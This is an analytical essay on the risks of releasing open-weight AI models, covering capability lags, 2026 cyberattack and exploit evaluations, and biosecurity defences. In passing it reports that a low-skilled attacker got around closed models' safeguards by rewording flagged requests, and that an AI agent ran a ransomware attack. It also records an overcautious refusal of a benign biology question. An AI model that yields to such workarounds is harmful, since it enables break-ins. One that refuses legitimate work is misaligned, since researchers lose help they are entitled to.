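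Open developers might also speed up, since they can buy access to the leading companies' public coding agents or run open ones. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". So Anthropic thinks others could copy at least part of what it's doing.

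They would need a lot of computing power to copy all of it. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. That is $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, and the heaviest users used nearly ten times as much. Leading companies also have better models than anyone can buy. METR described three that Anthropic had finished since July but not released. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leaders could use more and better automated workers to increase their advantage.

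Accelerated research favours the timing reply if closed developers keep their methods to themselves and defenders can install what the new models produce. It favours supporters of a ban if the methods spread, or if defence depends on slow institutions. A growing lag on new, private tests would show that the leaders were pulling away, but the public may learn of it late because developers keep their best models internal. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. OpenAI says governments should require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. Without such reports, outsiders have little evidence beyond the public models.

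### Jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but one new model can bring a large gain all at once. Suppose a closed developer's next model is four times as capable as its last. With a six-month lag and a two-month delay, defenders benefit from the gain four months before attackers do, and at the fast rate their advantage during that time is 8.6 instead of 2.2. With a nine-month delay, attackers benefit three months before defenders do, and the defenders' advantage during that time is only 0.14.

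A jump also shortens the warning before the closed model appears. When progress is gradual, testers see a model that can almost do something dangerous, and governments can start preparing while it still fails. If capability jumps from well below T to well above it between one model and the next, Toner's adaptation buffer starts only when the developer discovers what it has built. Everyone then has at most L months to prepare, and less if the developer keeps the discovery quiet.

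Developers often know about a jump in capabilities long before the public does. SemiAnalysis says GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, the public model that followed. A developer that tells defenders about a jump as soon as training ends can give them back some of the warning time they lost.

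How long the lag lasts after a jump depends on what caused the jump. Reasoning was easy to copy. A commenter on *It Is Untenable* points out that developers reproduced it within months, some for under $5,000. In one case, $4,500 of extra training made a tiny open model competitive with frontier models in high school mathematics, though it remained very poor at almost everything else. A jump that comes from a much larger training run is harder to reproduce, because a follower needs the chips as well as the idea.

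SemiAnalysis describes the history of language models as a series of such jumps. A closed developer gets ahead with a new approach, and the others work out what it did and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model on SemiAnalysis's tests. In the next period, when models began to work as agents, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open models take to catch up halves with each period.

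Another halving would leave a lag of about two and a half to three months. Even with a defence delay of two months, the defenders' advantage at the fast rate would then be 1.1 to 1.2. But three periods are very few to extrapolate from, and SemiAnalysis chose different tests for each. Its staff also still preferred Fable 5 for daily work in August 2026, although the open Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

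The most worrying jump would come from an open developer, because open models would then match or lead closed ones and defenders would have no stronger model to use. Lambert thinks open models could take the lead only through some fundamental innovation, such as making training a hundred times cheaper, and he doubts this will happen. If it does, he expects it in China, where companies build on each other's published work.

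Jumps in capability strengthen the case for a ban, or at least for a waiting period after each new frontier model, unless the jump is hard to copy and defenders are quick. At first, a jump is hard to tell from a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. After a single jump, progress would have returned to its old rate within a few releases. Scores instead kept rising quickly for two years, so reasoning models seem to have brought more than a jump. The next few releases will provide the same test of Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores.

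### When closed developers stop

Closed developers might also stop just after reaching T, because they can't get any further or because they agree to pause. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not.

If open developers carry on as before, they reach T six months after the closed developers stop. With a two-month delay, the defenders' advantage starts at 2.2, falls to 1.5 after four months and reaches 1 after six, because both sides then have models at the same level. With a nine-month delay, the advantage stays at 0.56 until the sixth month and then rises, reaching 1 in the ninth, when the defenders finish installing what they built at the start. A stop therefore hurts defenders who were ahead and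 helps those who were behind. But if open developers go past the frozen level, both groups of defenders fall behind.

*It Is Untenable* gives the pessimistic view. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, developers slow down to make their systems safe. The post argues that this slowdown might reduce the risk of losing control of the closed models but increase the risk from open ones, since people would have "longer to wait for the superintelligent AI policeman to arrive".

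But open developers probably wouldn't carry on as before, because they learn a lot from the leaders. The economist Li Gan has built a model of this. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower that trails by six months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning any knowledge that it gets from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap every month:

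follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

When the leader stops, the second term, diffusion, shrinks as the follower catches up. Diffusion alone would still leave 28% of the gap after a year. In Gan's main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

With these numbers, a pause is a considerable help to defenders who are slow. If their delay is nine months, they finish three months before the open model reaches T, with tools as good as the attackers'. Without the pause, the open model would have arrived three months before their defences were ready. If equally good tools are enough to stop the attackers, these defenders succeed only because of the pause.

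However, Gan took both the 12 months and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, and then chose values for the follower's research and for diffusion that fit them. The 81% follows from those choices, and nobody has measured it. The model does show how a follower that depends on copying slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

Open developers may depend on copying less than Gan assumes. Lambert attributes a large part of their success to constant distillation, but thinks it matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, since a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a better model's answers. Closed developers who pause at T would also still have a model at T. If they sell access to it, others can distil it until they reach T too. If they keep it in-house, only the defenders they choose can use it.

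A stall caused by a general chip shortage would slow open developers too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if computing power grows more slowly, harder capability levels are delayed longer than easier ones. If T is still some way off when the shortage begins, everyone has more time before it is reached. If closed models have just passed T, the shortage mostly delays the first open model to reach it.

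In general, a stop at T strengthens the case for a ban where defenders need better tools than the attackers, and it strengthens the timing reply where defenders only need time. Anyone considering a pause could watch how open models progress in its first few months. If their scores flatten as they approach those of the paused closed models, they were relying on the leaders. If they pass those scores without slowing, the pause is using up the defenders' advantage, and the closed developers have a reason to restart.

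### The compute gap with China

Most of the best open models come from China, so the difference in computing power between American and Chinese companies affects nearly all of these paths. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, mainly because the follower's research is slow. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months.

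Defenders with a two-month delay are ready in either case, but those with a nine-month delay are far too late in the second. The compute gap therefore helps slow defenders most, and a government that lets it close has to speed up its defences to compensate. However, Gan's comparison concerns a follower that starts with equal computing power, and chips bought today would take time to close the gap.

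A long pause could weaken the protection even if neither country cheated at first. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months. Two years into a mutual pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need only 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier, down from 12 at the start, even though the capability gap hadn't changed. A pause that also limited chips would avoid this, but governments would have to count them.

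The effect of the compute gap without a pause is less certain. Developers of open models kept pace with far richer American companies through early 2026, which suggests that a shortage of chips doesn't slow a follower very much when it can learn from a leader. The shortage should matter more if AI agents do a growing share of research, because the agents need chips too. A Chinese company that overtook the leaders might also stop publishing its best models, since it could then make more money by selling access to them.

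A persistent compute gap favours the timing reply, while a shrinking gap favours supporters of a ban as long as the Chinese companies keep publishing. The next jump that closed developers achieve through sheer size would be a good test of how much the chip shortage matters. If open developers take much longer to match it on private tests than the few months they needed for reasoning, the shortage is holding them back. If they match it just as quickly, the lead depends mostly on ideas, and chip controls won't protect it for long.

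## Cyberattack and defence in 2026

In 2026, something close to the situation Marks described happened in computer security. A closed model was much better at hacking than any before it, its developer gave it to defenders first, and a roughly comparable open model followed within five months. This is the nearest thing so far to a test of the timing reply, though nobody designed it as one.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit for it, and a model can be better at one of these tasks than the other.

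### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

The jump that AISI recorded in April came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen public tests, most of which measured exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations whose software many others depend on, such as Apple, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. As Ee and Kraprayoon describe, OpenAI gave access to more defenders, with different levels of access and safeguards.

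Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used the model for defence. It had been scanning its code with frontier models since February, and had found 22 security flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. With an early version of Mythos Preview it found 271 more, which it fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for one hole, while defenders couldn't search the whole program that thoroughly. If a model makes every search easy, defenders can search everywhere. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could discover but the model couldn't, and it concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

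Buntz (2026) reports in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* that only three of the 271 flaws deserved their own entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The others were mostly minor, or in old code that nobody would have had time to check by hand. But attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so removing minor ones can still help. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 31 a year earlier.

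Most software doesn't have a team like Mozilla's. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in their own products, hundreds of them serious. Anthropic also used the model on over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which have only a few maintainers. According to Aspen Digital, this produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which 1,587 turned out to be real and serious. By 22 May, about six weeks into the head start, maintainers had fixed 75 of those 1,587, about one in twenty, and Anthropic had told them about only a third.

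The count surely rose after that. If maintainers had kept up the same pace until the end of August, they would have fixed about 240, or 15% of the total. The real pace may have been faster, since the first fixes probably took the longest to organise. But maintainers would have had to work more than six times as fast to fix all 1,587 by then. Outsiders can't check the May figures very well, because Anthropic didn't publish the data behind them.

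Defenders didn't need Mythos Preview for some of this work. The researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of its findings with older Claude models and a good scaffold, and the security company Aisle says it matched or beat Mythos in some open-source code using models anyone can get. This helps defenders who weren't on Anthropic's list, but it also means some skilled attackers could probably do part of what Mythos Preview did before any single open model matched it.

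### When open models reached the April level

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, wasn't at that level. CAISI compared its cyber skills to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the February model that had found 22 flaws in Firefox. The security-testing company XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

Kimi K3 got closer in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers ran it ten times on the simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 in one of the ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven.

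But Kimi K3 was still bad at building exploits. The same testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. It didn't turn any of them into an attack that took over the target, while the best closed models did so with about 20.

GLM-5.3 did much better. Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking tasks. When the company announced the model on 14 August, it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding them that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies could use the model in the meantime, so Z.ai also gave defenders a small head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to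 register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on the same Chrome flaws, with ten attempts at each. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is too small to mean much. In a separate session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read a visitor's files. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of malicious actors.

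Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and would benefit if people became more afraid of open ones. But CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far. It estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That would put GLM-5.3 at about the level those systems had reached in April or May.

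Lee and Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months is harder to interpret. Counting back from its publication in mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, just before or after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, well before the jump.

There is less evidence about whole attacks on networks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. This shows that GLM-5.3 was behind the frontier in the autumn, but because GPT-6 Astra is a much later model than Mythos Preview, it does not show whether GLM-5.3 had reached the April frontier.

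It's reasonable to say that an open model, GLM-5.3, reached the April level of exploit-building at the end of August, after a little under five months. By then, the best closed models had probably moved well past Mythos Preview. They scored 20 out of 41 (about 49%) in AISI and CAISI's tests in July, far above Mythos Preview's 14% in Anthropic's test, though the tests may have differed in other ways.

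### Fixes that reveal the flaw

A fix can help attackers before it protects anyone. Firefox's source code is public, so people can see a change before users receive the update containing it. Anyone who works out which flaw the change repairs can attack every copy of the browser that hasn't been updated. Security people call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap. Working out an attack from a fix used to take rare expertise, which gave users some time to update.

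Anthropic had already reported that a closed model, Mythos Preview, could turn security fixes into working exploits by itself. It did so for eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. From 21 Windows fixes, it also built eight attacks that gave full control of a computer, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Anthropic concluded that one person could now exploit a month's worth of fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, The Decoder reports.

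In October, Epoch AI found that an open model could do something similar. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 attack six releases of Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacker could steal files from a user's computer if the user simply opened a malicious web page. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that the releases dated from 17 September to 26 October and that the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack.

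Every attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found independently each time. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Half a year after Mozilla's major clean-up with Mythos Preview, Firefox still had at least one serious flaw that an open model could find. Mythos Preview may have missed it, or Mozilla may have introduced it later, since it changes the browser all the time. Either way, defenders can't rely on one thorough search and have to keep searching as the code changes.

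Epoch also tried to attack Chrome, and failed after spending about $100,000. A better model might succeed, but with a model at GLM-5.3's level, this kind of attack cost at least a hundred times more against Chrome than against the other browser. Chrome users had some protection that did not depend on how far ahead closed models were.

Even Chrome users are exposed if they don't update. Anthropic's testers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and at a cost of $20.40.

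These results leave little time for a fix to reach users. Suppose a user gets an update ten days after the fix becomes visible, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. The user is exposed for eight days. If a better model lets the attacker finish in one day, the exposure grows only to nine days. If the update arrives in three days instead of ten, the exposure falls to one or two days, depending on the attacker's speed. Once attackers need only a day or two, delivering updates faster protects users much more than making exploits slightly harder to build.

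Each fix to public code that programmes like Glasswing help produce also gives attackers a hint about the flaw, so a month with 423 fixes reveals more than a month with 31. The benefit probably outweighs the risk for a browser that updates itself within days. But a hospital that runs the same open-source code and updates it only twice a year can remain vulnerable long after attackers get the hints.

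Mozilla responded on 29 October with a plan that doesn't require a stronger model. Since an attacker has to break through more than one layer of Firefox, Mozilla wants to avoid exposing fixes for different layers at the same time. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that someone who works out the first flaw from a fix would have fewer clues for finding the second. Mozilla also keeps some tests private until the update has gone out, because a test for a flaw can show how to trigger it.

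### Attacks and the models behind them

By the time Epoch published its results, reports of real attacks were also rising. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October that people called Black October. It included PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language behind many websites, and a flaw in GitLab, where programmers store and share code. News of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed soon afterwards. Lambert gives this incident little weight because crypto companies have been hacked for years.

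The October disclosures aren't evidence of harm from an open release, because they are reports of flaws rather than of attacks. Disclosures had already spiked after Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July, and Epoch took the spike as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. If defenders find a flaw first and publish a fix, events are going as the timing reply requires. The danger comes afterwards, when attackers could use open models to exploit the fix before everyone has installed it.

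Two well-documented attacks from earlier in the year involved closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes one in which a man with little skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. They flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open model small enough to run on his own computer.

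The July break-in at Hugging Face also came from closed models, in this case OpenAI's, during a test. That month, the security company Sysdig described what was probably the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. When its exploit failed, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds.

Whether attackers use open or closed models matters a lot for the argument about a ban on open releases. Such a ban would not have stopped the man who broke into 14 companies, because he used a closed model. Closed developers can shut accounts like his only if they notice them, and his drew little notice. An attacker with an open model doesn't have to hide from a developer. A simple count of AI-assisted attacks doesn't show which were carried out with open models and which with closed ones.

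### Did the head start help?

On the more hopeful reading, events largely matched the timing reply's prediction. Stronger closed models existed first, defenders used them to fix flaws in widely used software, and no catastrophe followed when an open model caught up. Lambert took roughly this view in early October. He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new level of danger.

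Lambert pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level of cyberattack capability and had been available for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He was arguing against strong predictions. Anthropic had written in April that if such skills spread to careless or hostile people, the fallout "could be severe", and Zvi Mowshowitz had written that Mythos Preview in attackers' hands "would be chaos".

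At the end of the month, after the wave of disclosures, he largely stood by what he had written but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how everyone maintains software. He took a report that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working. An exploit alone also isn't a disaster, because the attackers in Epoch's example would still have had to get people to visit their web page.

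The less hopeful reading is based on the organisations that the head start never reached. Aspen Digital cites a public dashboard that put the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at under one day. An organisation that takes weeks to install updates is exposed for nearly all of those weeks, however good the closed models are. In the terms used earlier, its problem is the defence delay more than the required advantage. A stronger closed model does little for it unless somebody turns the model's findings into updates and installs them.

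Hugging Face is the usual example of how open models help defenders. During the July break-in, the company's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate after closed models had refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. SaferAI had also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

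Both have a point, because they have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face employs engineers who can set up an open model in the middle of an attack and change their alarms the following week. For a company like that, a good open model is worth having even if attackers have it too. The same model is useful to people attacking a hospital but of little use to the hospital itself. The damage from an open release therefore depends on how many important organisations are more like the hospital, and a few well-prepared technology companies are poor evidence about that.

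### The missing comparison

Lambert's claim about April mistakenly relies on defences that people built later. When GLM-5.3 was released, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. They had found over 10,000 flaws, and Firefox alone had received hundreds of fixes. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had told company boards that they had months to prepare, not years. If the danger threshold rose during that time, a quiet September can't show that the same capability would have been safe in April. Judging a future release by today's defences, as the threshold argument does, is the same mistake in the other direction.

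Supporters of a ban face a similar difficulty with the autumn attacks. Reports of hacks rose in October, after GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, but the release wasn't the only possible cause. Attackers could also use closed models, open models from earlier in the year, and better tools for running either. Without GLM-5.3, some of its users might have talked a closed model into helping, as the man who broke into 14 companies did.

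Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country had 100 AI-assisted breaches a month in spring and 400 in October. Perhaps it would have had 350 in October without GLM-5.3, and 800 if defenders hadn't used their head start with Mythos Preview to fix anything. Then the open release added only 50 breaches a month, and the head start prevented 400. But perhaps it would have had 150 without GLM-5.3 and 420 without the head start. Then the release added 250, most of the rise since spring, and the head start prevented only 20. The observed total is 400 in both cases, so counting breaches more precisely wouldn't show which is right. That depends on how many breaches there would have been without the release or the head start, which nobody can observe.

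Defenders' successes are especially easy to overlook. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that criminals would have found in October, there is no breach to report, whereas a flaw that defenders missed can end up in the news. A list of incidents will therefore tend to understate how much a head start helped defenders. Counting fixed flaws will overstate it, because attackers would never have used most of them.

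Some evidence could narrow the range. Investigators could record which model an attacker used whenever they find out. They know this about the man who broke into 14 companies because they obtained his working files. Researchers could also see whether, after August, attackers exploited unchecked software more often than similar software that Glasswing's partners had checked. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic chose its partners partly for their importance, and large companies like Apple were better defended to begin with.

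The threshold argument concerns a level at which universal access would be catastrophic, and the attacks of 2026, though serious, were well short of that. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have been below the threshold for cyberattacks in its first two months. We don't know how much of that was due to the head start and how much to the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe even in April. Two months is also a short trial, because nobody can withdraw the model and people can keep improving it and the tools around it.

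## Biological weapons, where a stronger model helps less

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with one release and sent it to users over the internet, but nobody can patch the human body that way. Richard Ngo, who generally favours open source, made this point in 2024 to explain his worry that attack will far outpace defence in the long run. He expects many new weapons of mass destruction as AI speeds up science. Even if defenders protect infrastructure, he argued, human bodies will remain a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target.

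A vaccine is the closest thing to a software patch. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. About eleven months passed before a regulator authorised the first vaccine of this type, and a year after that billions of people still hadn't had a dose of any Covid vaccine. A better AI model might have improved the design, but trials, factories and distribution took up most of the remaining time, and a better model does much less to speed those up. Other defences are slow for similar reasons. Countries need factories to make protective equipment, laboratories and staff to spot a new disease early, and laws to make DNA suppliers check their orders.

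Attackers are slow too, because they have to work with living material. The AI agent in July's ransomware attack rewrote its failed exploit in 31 seconds, but a failed laboratory step can set an attacker back weeks, which gives the authorities more chances to notice. Still, an attacker has to succeed only once, and a vaccine then has to reach nearly everybody. The defence delay in biology can therefore last years, while closed models are only months ahead of open ones.

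### From Claude Opus 4 to open models

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company worries most about biological weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had reached this threshold. But Opus 4 did so much better than its predecessor on key tests that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, co-founder Jared Kaplan described the worry that a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, could get a far more destructive weapon.

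Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes separate programs that read what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous information. The company also looks for people who have found ways around the blocks, and pays outsiders to report such workarounds. More than 100 security measures protect the weights from thieves. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take long enough for someone to notice. An open-weight model with the same abilities would have none of this protection.

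It's hard to say exactly when an open model first matched Opus 4 in biology. If open models were four to ten months behind, as they were on other tests, one would have matched it between September 2025 and March 2026. The evidence is stronger by June 2026, when GLM-5.2 came out. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. GPT-5.5 was about eleven months newer than Opus 4, so GLM-5.2 was probably ahead of Opus 4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports this, rating the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Open models therefore probably reached this threshold no more than thirteen months after Opus 4.

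GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or a weapon. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI didn't grade whether the answers were right, so a model that confidently gave bad instructions would do badly on this test of safeguards even if it were of little use to a terrorist.

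Refusals also hinder legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in September, in which a molecular biologist graded reports on a harmless question about preparing patient samples. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85% at their highest effort settings, and Claude Opus 5 got 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question proves little about the models' relative skill, but legitimate researchers, including those working on vaccines, have a reason to want capable open models.

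### What governments did in the meantime

The defence mentioned most often is screening DNA orders, as Marks suggested. American suppliers, which make DNA to specification for laboratories, did this voluntarily for years. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads one of these suppliers, asks for regulation. He explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that doesn't.

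On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, the US government replaced its 2024 DNA screening guidelines with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the order. The policy also requires new benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

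The policy comes into full force in October 2027, but private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money will still be able to buy from any supplier. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes several biosecurity experts who welcome the policy but see other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the many machines already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to enforce the policy, isn't guaranteed enough money to do so. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are making similar efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

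October 2027 is 29 months after Opus 4's release. Open models took at most thirteen months to catch up, so the closed models' lead ended long before this defence was ready. Hardly any of the delay was due to a lack of AI. Suppliers already had screening software, but the government still had to write rules, make them compulsory and pay for enforcement. If Anthropic had released a model ten times as capable as Opus 4, the policy would probably have arrived no sooner.

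AI may help more with improving the screening software. Most screening compares an order with a list of known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. Screeners then have to predict what the sequence would do. American suppliers were due to start checking for this on 13 October 2026, but Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days earlier they were still waiting for the guidance the government had promised.

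Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab aims to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The lab may produce useful defences, but it was too new to have affected the danger threshold when GLM-5.2 came out.

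### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Soon after Anthropic released Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* that an open model at this level would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had such abilities. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

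If the increase were exactly 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year. For the toll to reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than Covid. Greenblatt doesn't break the figure down, but he stresses that rare, extreme outcomes account for much of it. One widely reported attack could also inspire others, as happens with mass shootings in the United States. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are, though he believes experts in the field would give a similar number.

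If he is right, biological attacks will kill nobody in almost every year, but tens of millions of people in a rare one. At 0.33% a year, the chance of a decade without such an attack is 97%. The months without one since GLM-5.2 came out are therefore almost no evidence against his estimate. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen every day, so a few months of data can at least show whether they're increasing.

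Greenblatt values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of release are that large. On those grounds alone, he would consider release harmful. But he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he thinks open models reduce that danger because outside researchers can study and modify them and the public learns sooner what AI can do. He guesses that this benefit outweighs the expected deaths.

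He still doesn't campaign for release, because that would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people who worry mainly about takeover would be making a mistake if they campaigned against it, because they would be starting a damaging political fight with supporters of open models to stop something that probably helps on balance. He'd rather they pressed companies to test their models properly, keep their safety promises and lobby for better DNA screening.

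This advice depends heavily on the 30%. Greenblatt says the trade wouldn't make sense if he expected people to handle the later risks reasonably well, so somebody who considers a takeover very unlikely could use his estimate of deaths to argue for a ban. His advice may also soon stop applying. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI research by perhaps 50%. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the best closed models may already be past the 50% mark, and open models usually follow within months.

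Greenblatt's reasoning is compatible with the timing reply. He expects the danger from models at this level to disappear once biodefence is good enough, perhaps with the help of far more capable AI. But he doesn't think the world has such defences yet, and he expects the threshold to fall in the meantime as scientists design more dangerous viruses and the knowledge becomes public.

### Reasons to expect fewer deaths

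Terrorists have a poor record with biological weapons. People who work on these risks often bring up Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and the cult's attempts to use biological agents had failed even though it had money and trained scientists. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but the FBI concluded that an experienced anthrax researcher at an army laboratory had sent them.

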